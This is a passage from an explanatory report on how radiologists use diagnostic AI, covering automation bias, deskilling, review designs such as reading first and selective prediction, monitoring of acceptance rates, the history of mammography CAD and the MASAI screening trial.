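| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
| Moves the right way, possibly too far | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
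| Moves the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

Errors are measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged across all readings, the AI's effect was near zero because large improvements in a quarter of readings almost exactly offset smaller losses in the rest, not because radiologists ignored the AI.

### Differences between radiologists

The average also hides differences between radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists from the same experiment and extended the analysis to 15 findings. With AI, the change in individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase on the same 100-point scale. These changes are noticeable, given that their errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal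 at all, the range was much wider, from a 5.6-point reduction to an 8.9-point increase.

Some of this spread is due to chance, because each radiologist read a limited number of X-rays. After adjusting for that, Yu and colleagues estimated that the half of radiologists who benefited most improved by about 0.5 points on average, while the other half got worse by about 0.4.

Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and skill were all poor predictors of which radiologists would benefit from AI. The apparently larger gains among the weakest radiologists were a statistical illusion. A radiologist who has an unlucky run on a set of X-rays will probably do better on the same X-rays next time, with or without AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.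 Any study that finds that AI helps weak readers and harms strong ones needs to rule out this illusion.

These results may be compatible with the mammography and aneurysm experiments, even though experience protected radiologists from false alarms in those experiments. Experience could protect radiologists from wrong advice without predicting their overall gain if inexperienced radiologists also benefit more from correct advice, as they seemed to in the aneurysm experiment.

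The AI's errors better predicted how its advice changed radiologists' accuracy. When its prediction was within 20 points of the panel's opinion, radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by nearly 17 points, though this happened in only 371 readings. Radiologists therefore could not reliably recognise the AI's worst predictions, even though they gave its predictions too little weight overall.

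How well radiologists know their own accuracy may also affect how much they gain from AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their accuracy. This makes sense under Bayes' rule, because people can't weigh their own opinion against the AI's without knowing how often each is right.

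### Reliance in hospitals

Radiologists may rely on AI more as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across over 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the AI's positive results, but only 12% by the second year. Over the whole period, they agreed with 84% of positive results and 97% of negative ones.

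As with the British trainees who came to agree with their AI more often, this drop in rejected flags could reflect either justified trust or less careful checking. Knowing the share of flags that are false would help to settle which. If 20 of every 100 flags are false, radiologists were dismissing at least 10 correct ones when they rejected 30, and accepting at least 8 false ones when they rejected only 12. They would have gone from relying on the AI too little to relying on it too much. If only 5 in 100 are false, they were still dismissing at least 7 correct flags in the second year.

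Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but a modest change in the number of missed clots might not affect mortality enough to be detected. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. At least some were probably relying on the AI too much or too little, unless they were seeing very different patients.

Doctors may also set AI results aside because they can't see the reasons for them. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz and colleagues, 2022) describes fieldwork in three departments of an American hospital where radiologists used AI to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The AI's results often conflicted with a radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. Only one department consistently used the results in its final decisions.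 Its radiologists worked to relate the results to what they knew, while those in the other two did not. This fits the idea that poor explainability leads to under-reliance, although ignoring a result is a mistake only if it would have improved the diagnosis.

### Combinations of people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23.

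The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Where people were more accurate, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, but still better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a study in which people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%.

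A hospital that must have a doctor sign every report needs to know whether doctors do better with AI than without it, and on average they do. Whether AI does better alone matters only if the hospital could let it report by itself. To find out, the hospital would need separate error rates for the AI, its radiologists and the two together, and few hospitals have all three.

The experiments varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any one product. Most tasks were not medical. The chest X-ray experiment found no average benefit from adding AI, even though the AI was better than most of the radiologists. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that giving people explanations or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference on average.

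*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind these results and argues that they underestimate what people can achieve with AI. Few of the experiments gave participants much opportunity to learn, for instance by telling them whether their answers were right. People and AI together did somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback. When participants received feedback, explanations were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone, but without feedback they were associated with worse results. The evidence is tentative because it comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

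If the argument is right, auditing could both measure the AI's errors and improve how radiologists use it. A hospital that investigates missed cancers could show the cases to its radiologists, who would learn where the AI tends to fail.

### Skill after long use of AI

Doctors who use AI for a long time may also become less skilled at working without it. The main evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, 795 before AI was introduced and 648 after. Adenoma detection fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the team adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

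The study took place between September 2021 and March 2022. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that AI use was randomly assigned after the technology was introduced, which makes it less likely that doctors saved it for particular patients. But patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI arrived, and Sánchez points out that a seasonal effect or a trend already under way could also explain the fall.

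A comment quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) were among those who wrote letters in response to the paper, and other researchers have since looked for the same effect.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find deskilling. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after losing access to it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

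| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in odds ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, which excludes a fall as large as the 31% in the Polish study. However, detection rates fell after AI for three of the six and rose for the other three.

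Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the team measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might disappear once doctors no longer have AI. They cite a study in which people's eyes moved less when they used this kind of software, so deskilling could come from a change in how doctors search. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors had become worse at finding the smallest ones. Its experienced doctors gained nothing from AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

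Other studies are more encouraging but no more conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but the study lasted three years, so doctors may have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

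It isn't clear how far any of this applies to radiology, because a doctor performing a colonoscopy has to steer the camera and search at the same time, while a radiologist can go back over a still image. If the Polish result reflects a change in how doctors search while AI is available, it is worrying for hospitals that use AI on most scans but not all, since radiologists would do worst on the scans the AI doesn't cover.

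## Ways of organising human review

A hospital can decide when radiologists see the AI's output, how much of it they see and whether anyone checks how they respond. These choices affect how many of the AI's mistakes radiologists catch.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and a radiologist reading without it would miss 20% of those. If the radiologist searches just as carefully when using the AI, 2% of all cancers go undetected, and the radiologist catches eight in every hundred that the AI alone would have missed. If the radiologist searches less carefully when the AI has marked nothing, and so misses 60% of the cancers it missed, 6% go undetected and the radiologist catches only four in every hundred.

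This assumes that the radiologist accepts every correct flag. Without that assumption, the calculation is:

*share of cancers missed = m × r + (1 − m) × q*

Here *m* is the share of cancers the AI misses, *r* is the share of those that the radiologist also misses, and *q* is the share of correct flags that the radiologist dismisses. With *m* at 10%, the results are:

| AI's misses that the radiologist also misses | Correct flags dismissed | Cancers missed overall |
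|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 2% |
| 60% | None | 6% |
| 20% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 5% | 10.5% |

In the last row, the radiologist and the AI together miss slightly more cancers than the AI would alone. Dismissing even one correct flag in 20 matters because most cancers are among the flagged cases. This mistake is easy to make in screening, where about 19 flags in 20 are false. A radiologist who accepted every flag would avoid it, but would recall 994 healthy people for every 10,000 screened.

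The 60% figure is realistic for some readers. If the AI missed 10% of cancers, the drop in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues measured in their eye-tracking experiment would raise the share missed by both the reader and the AI from 2.9% to 6.1%. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, acknowledges that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that people and AI will catch each other's errors.

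### Reading before seeing the AI

An obvious remedy is to have radiologists record an opinion before they see the AI's output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, while the other eight recorded their answers first and could revise them after seeing it.

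The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. On findings where experts usually agree, they were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at 90% and 91%.

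Those who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. They probably should have revised more. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was 94% accurate while they were 90% accurate. Since each finding was either present or absent, the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. However, "right" here means agreeing with the majority of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists, and the team had deliberately chosen X-rays on which the panel was divided.

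A more recent experiment found almost no benefit from having radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's suggestion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step. Radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first, and in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after an initial reading. This difference could easily be due to chance.

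It isn't clear why these radiologists were so much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists. Perhaps moving by one category feels like a refinement, whereas changing "absent" to "present" means admitting a mistake. If so, the benefit of reading first depends on the type of answer the radiologist gives.

Even if reading the scan before seeing the AI's output doesn't improve the final diagnosis, it gives auditors opinions the AI hasn't influenced, with no need for separate blinded readings. It may also reduce blame after a mistake, as the experiment with mock jurors suggested.

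### AI alongside the radiologist, or as a separate reader

*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, says that companies have tested most commercial products for one of two uses. In concurrent use, radiologists see the AI's results while they read the scan, and in second-reader use they see the results only afterwards. The guide cites several studies in which radiologists searched for lung nodules faster with concurrent software than with second-reader software, but with slightly worse performance.

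Older research suggests that the loss can be larger when the software is poor. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites mammography studies in which a poorly performing program significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy when they used it concurrently. It also cites a study in which reading with concurrent software was faster but less sensitive than reading without it.

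Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found the same combination with modern AI. Sensitivity fell, as described earlier, and the average time for two radiologists to read a mammogram fell from 21 seconds to 13. But concurrent AI doesn't always lower detection. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study published in July 2026 in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. General radiologists may gain more from correct flags, which would offset a larger loss on the cancers the AI misses.

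In programmes that use double reading, AI can instead replace one of the two radiologists. The AI can't influence the remaining radiologist's reading if that radiologist never sees its output. Doctors discuss a case only when at least one reader flags it. In the earlier calculation, this arrangement would keep the share of cancers that neither reader flags at 2%. The doctors would discuss about a tenth of examinations because of the AI's flags, plus any that only the radiologist flagged. It protects the final decision less well than the first reading, because the doctors could still dismiss a correct flag during the discussion.

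### Withholding some of the AI's outputs

A hospital could hide the AI results most likely to mislead radiologists, instead of changing when radiologists see them. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. Researchers have mostly tested it in simulations that combine an AI's stored predictions with decisions people made without AI. These simulations assume that people who know the AI has withheld a result will decide as they would without AI.

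Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. The clinicians used patients' records and chest X-rays to decide how to treat acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause this condition, alone or together, and the AI gave a separate score for each. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, about half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's scores, while the rest saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong scores.

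The results for the conditions with misleading predictions were as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient did not have | Failed to treat a condition the patient had |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's wrong prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI had withheld its prediction | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Accuracy was still lower than without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

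Clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the displayed scores made the other conditions come to mind more easily. The rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, although the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

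Selective prediction would probably work less well in a hospital. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. A hospital doesn't know which predictions are wrong. It could withhold those with low confidence, but radiologists would still see the AI's confident mistakes.

A more radical version lets the AI decide the cases on which it is confident and gives radiologists the rest. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports a Dutch study that applied this strategy retrospectively to more than 40,000 screening examinations. The strategy would have reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection. But a retrospective test can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew they were receiving only the examinations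 on which the AI was uncertain. They might defer to the AI less and search more carefully, or recall too many healthy women.

### Displaying confidence and known weaknesses

Hospitals can also show radiologists every output but tell them how much to trust it. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that AI tools should give a confidence estimate for each case, because no radiologist can know the details of many different products. She also wants radiologists to learn when a tool tends to fail. It might, for example, be wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved.

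The experiment with veterinary radiologists suggests that people may pay more attention to a simple flag than to a confidence score. Their screens displayed the AI's confidence in each finding, with a red triangle if it was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings with a confidence of 55% to 59%, but 48% of those at 60% to 65%. Such a small difference in confidence should hardly matter, so the triangle probably caused most of the increase. The increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%, among radiologists who answered before seeing the output.

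General instruction about AI has had little effect in experiments. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists videos about AI's strengths, its weaknesses or both, but radiologists in every group still followed its suggestions, including the wrong ones. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* reports that neither the type of introductory tutorial nor the type of AI output significantly affected how radiologists assessed lung nodules. That study included only 140 assessments, so it could have missed a modest effect. Neither result rules out a benefit from teaching radiologists about a particular product's failures, such as its errors on scans with surgical staples.

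Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a system that shows radiologists how reliable its predictions are, which researchers presented at the RSNA conference that ended in December 2026. The system sorts mammograms into three zones. In two of them, radiologists can rely on the AI's positive or negative prediction, and in the third they should rely on their own judgement. Hall reports a mean sensitivity of 95% for this system (93% in the article's summary), compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading. Specificity did not differ significantly.

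These figures are hard to interpret because Hall doesn't give the number of radiologists or mammograms, or make clear whether the 95% describes radiologists who used the system or the system itself. If it describes the system, it isn't evidence of how radiologists perform with it. They might ignore the zones or search less carefully in the negative one, and the clinicians who received no prediction from Jabbour's AI did not simply return to their usual performance. The mammograms were also very different from those in ordinary screening. About a third of the examinations that unassisted readers cleared showed cancer, compared with well below 1% in a screening programme. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that the system needs larger reader studies and tests in more diverse populations.

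### Explanations

Many developers hope that radiologists will reject wrong advice if they can see the reasons for it. The most common explanation in imaging is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that assessed this. But greater trust helps only if clinicians trust the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong.

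Better-designed studies found little benefit from heat maps. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and heat maps, but the last increase could be due to chance. When the explanations led neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In another study, 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with heat maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

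Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations were safe, for instance by including cases the AI got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even when it was wrong.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues ran the largest experiment on radiologists that the review discusses. They asked 92 radiologists to rate 15 pairs of mammograms, with an AI suggestion for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists received only the suggestions, others could also open a heat map, and others could see a heat map and details such as the shape and density of a lump. Radiologists in every group tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand, so they may not resemble those of a real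 model.

Pesapane's experiment had the opposite result. Heat maps from a real model reduced the share of readings in which radiologists followed wrong advice from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the AI first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they saw it second. But the experiment had only six readers, and they always saw the heat maps last, on their third reading of the same mammograms.

The researchers' method of creating errors may also have made the heat maps unusually helpful. If they changed the AI's suggested category but not its heat map, the heat map would still reflect the original output and might contradict the false suggestion. When a real model makes a mistake, its heat map is more likely to support that mistake. If the model misses a cancer and gave it little weight, the heat map is also unlikely to help, because it would direct the radiologist elsewhere.

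Marking suspicious areas on some X-rays might also help radiologists find cancers on unmarked ones. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers on X-rays that the AI had labelled normal, compared with 20.7% when the AI also drew boxes on the X-rays it labelled abnormal. The team suggests that the boxes saved effort that radiologists could spend on the apparently normal X-rays. However, the session with boxes came last, and the experiment was small.

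Explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives look more promising. Ud Din and colleagues describe a system that shows evidence both for and against a diagnosis. It improved accuracy and helped ten clinicians judge when to trust the AI. Another system, which displayed similar past cases, raised the accuracy of 16 clinicians from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both studies were small. The strongest study of this kind of explanation had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts, and it mainly measured trust, understanding and satisfaction.

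### Monitoring the reviewers

None of these designs guarantees that radiologists will catch the AI's mistakes, so some managers also monitor how often radiologists agree with it. Kottler gives the example of a radiologist who accepts 99 of every 100 results from an AI that is known to be 95% accurate. That radiologist must be accepting at least four of the five wrong results, so her team would talk to them.

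A normal acceptance rate is less informative. A radiologist who accepts 95 of 100 results might have rejected all five wrong ones, or rejected five correct ones and accepted every mistake. Managers would have to check some of the rejected results to know which happened.

The acceptance rate is especially poor at revealing missed cancers. In the example of 10,000 screening examinations, the AI is right about 9,000 people, so a perfect radiologist would agree with it 9,000 times. A radiologist who judged every flag correctly but automatically accepted every all-clear would agree with it 9,006 times. The second radiologist would miss all six of the cancers that the AI missed, but nobody could tell this from the acceptance rate.

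The comparison also depends on an independent measurement of the AI's accuracy. Signed reports can't provide one, because if radiologists accept 99% of the AI's results, the AI will appear 99% accurate when judged against their reports, and their acceptance rate will seem right. An old measurement can also mislead managers. If a software update lowers the AI's accuracy from 95% to 85%, a radiologist who still accepts 95% of its results will seem to be doing well.

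Human review therefore can't fully replace an audit. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, reached a similar conclusion in an editorial on the eye-tracking experiment, which Hall quotes. She warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook changes after a software update. She thought the most reliable solution was probably for each institution to regularly test its AI on a separate set of examinations representative of its own patients.

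A hospital could monitor radiologists more directly by inserting test cases with known answers into their work. It could choose cases like those in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, which included 14 cancers that the AI had missed, although the readers in that experiment knew they were in a study. If a hospital gave each radiologist 14 such cases over a year and expected them to find at least eight, a radiologist who finds 70% of these cancers on average would fail by chance about one year in 11, while one who finds only 40% would pass about one year in seven. The test would therefore identify some radiologists who need help, but it would be a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

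Test cases also have practical problems. They have to look like ordinary examinations, including any earlier images, and the hospital must ensure that nobody acts on the reports. Adding cancers to the worklist could also make radiologists more vigilant, which would be good for patients but would make the results less typical of normal work. To include cancers that its AI misses, the hospital must already have found some, which again requires an audit.

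### Whether extra reading removes the time saved

A hospital that bought AI to save time could object that these safeguards defeat the purpose. If radiologists have to read every scan in full before they see the AI's output, the AI can't shorten that reading, and checking its output afterwards takes more time. Inserting test cases and reading sample scans without AI also add work.

One reply is that AI often saves little time. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that radiologists took an average of 30.8 seconds to read a mammogram with AI and 29.4 seconds without it, not a significant difference. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers took 34 seconds on examinations with at least four AI marks and 25 seconds on those with none, according to AuntMinnie. Some of that gap may be because complicated images attract more marks. If a product saves no time,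 the hospital has to justify it by the extra disease it helps find, and there is less to lose by reading first.

Reading the X-ray before seeing the AI's output may also add less time than people expect. In the veterinary experiment, radiologists in both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. The groups were small and individual speeds varied widely, so this doesn't rule out a moderate delay. Those who saw the AI's output from the start may have spent some of their time considering it, while those who answered first mostly kept their original answers.

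The objection is more serious where AI does make reading faster. The Swedish radiologists saved 8 seconds per mammogram, or about 22 hours for every 10,000 examinations. A hospital could have them read a random tenth of those examinations without AI and lose only about two of the hours saved. But that sample of 1,000 examinations would contain only around six cancers, far too few to show how much its radiologists defer to the AI's all-clear.

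Saving time can also benefit patients. If scans wait weeks for a radiologist, faster reading could lead to earlier treatment, and that benefit could outweigh the harm from a few more missed findings. To judge whether it does, the hospital would need to know how many findings its radiologists miss with the AI and how much harm the delays cause.

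## Breast screening, where missed cancers are counted

Few hospitals know how many findings their radiologists miss, with or without AI. Organised breast screening programmes have a better idea than most because they keep track of the women they clear. If radiologists still read almost every image mainly because errors are hard to measure, these programmes should be among the first to hand some of the reading to AI.

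### How a programme finds its missed cancers

A screening programme invites people from a list, so it knows who attended, when, and with what result. The British programme invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years, and two trained readers examine each mammogram, as *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* explains. Cancer registries separately record diagnoses from all the hospitals in an area. By matching registry records with the programme's, researchers can identify women who developed cancer after a clear mammogram, even if they were treated at a different hospital. The next round of screening also picks up some of the slower-growing cancers that the last one missed.

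Researchers can't justify biopsies for thousands of apparently healthy women, but most cancers that are dangerous become apparent within a few years. Following the women up therefore avoids much of the verification bias in ordinary hospital records, provided that researchers count the later cancers. But in the review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, two of the six studies that reported error rates for AI counted only cancers found at screening.

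Some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram or start growing after it, so not every one is a mistake. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers. Experts have to re-examine the old images to find out which. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test on the earlier mammograms of 31 women who had interval cancers, mixed with 89 negative cases. The researchers classed 11 of the cancers as outright misses and 20 as showing only minimal signs. Older detection software marked 10 of the 11 misses, but it also marked something on 73 of the 89 negative cases.

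Measured sensitivity also depends on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7%, compared with 54.1% for the AI. In a recent Swedish trial, standard reading had a sensitivity of 73.8% over about two years. The British figure is for one reader instead of two, and the longer follow-up includes more cancers that nobody could have seen at screening, so the British readers weren't necessarily worse. Comparisons are much more reliable within a single programme, where cancers are counted by the same rules with and without AI.

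### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Even when good outcome data can be collected, people may adopt a tool without waiting for them. The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms in 1998, when the early evidence came from laboratory studies of how often it marked cancers on selected images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

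From March 2003, Medicare paid $19.13 for each use of computer-aided detection (CAD), according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Of this, $3.31 was for the radiologist's work and $15.82 was for technical costs such as equipment. A clinic that screened 10,000 Medicare patients a year could therefore collect about $158,000 towards the cost of the machine. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* argues that Medicare raised the payment because low fees had left too few skilled radiologists reading mammograms.

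The study of 43 American clinics described earlier appeared in 2007, when CAD was already common. At the seven clinics that adopted it, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had mammograms there after the change, too few to tell whether the rise was real. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres found a smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and no change in sensitivity, according to NEJM Clinician.

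Lehman and colleagues then studied newer, digital mammograms. They matched 625,625 examinations from 2003 to 2009 with tumour registries, which identified 3,159 women who had cancer within a year. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it doesn't explain the result.

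The study also included 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. This result fits the 2004 experiment in which readers overlooked cancers the software had not marked. Lehman and colleagues urge caution, however, because it comes from a subgroup. None of these three studies randomly assigned women to CAD, so the women or the clinics may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

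Use of the software spread despite the poor results. In the registries that Lehman and colleagues used, the share of screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose to 83% in 2012, partly because clinics were replacing film. CAD cost more than $400 million a year. A commentary published with the 2015 study called on Medicare to stop covering it, according to The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

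The separate billing codes for CAD ended in 2017, a year before the date Works in Progress gives for the end of extra payment. EmblemHealth (2016), a health insurer, told doctors that new codes from January 2017 would cover the mammogram and CAD together. CMS's *FAQ mammography services coding direct digital imaging* describes Medicare's codes as including CAD "when performed", so a clinic would earn the same with or without it. The research may have contributed to this decision, but combining codes is also a routine way to simplify billing. Separate payment lasted about ten years after the first of these studies showed more false alarms and no clear benefit.

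*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a British trial that compared one reader using CAD with two readers. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* reports that the two arrangements performed similarly. The British programme still uses two readers, even though the software might have replaced one of them. American clinics kept using software that seemed not to help, so measured outcomes seem to have had little influence on either country's decision.

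### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on modern AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four Swedish screening sites. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI.

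In the AI group, a commercial product called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of examinations had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is roughly 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which matches the 44% reduction in reading the trial reported.

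An early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. Sánchez notes that this difference was not quite statistically significant, so at that stage it showed mainly that detection had not fallen. The full figures were clearer:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
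| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question in MASAI was whether AI-supported screening would lead to more interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, so the researchers needed good evidence that the interval cancer rate with AI was less than 1.2 times the standard rate. The observed ratio was 0.88, and AI-supported screening met the criterion because the confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, was entirely below 1.2.

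It passed narrowly. By the usual approximation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have pushed the upper limit above 1.2. The most likely effect is still a small decrease in interval cancers, but a 20% increase would mean about 35 extra per 100,000 women, and each programme has to decide whether to accept that risk in exchange for 44% less reading.

The trial didn't establish the 12% reduction in interval cancers that press coverage described, because the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also calls the reduction nonsignificant. Interval cancers of aggressive subtypes fell proportionally more, from 59 to 43, but a difference of that size could also arise by chance.

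A real benefit would be hard to detect in these numbers. If radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group, even perfect reading would have prevented only about 19 to 28 of them, so a reduction of 11 would be a large share of the possible improvement.

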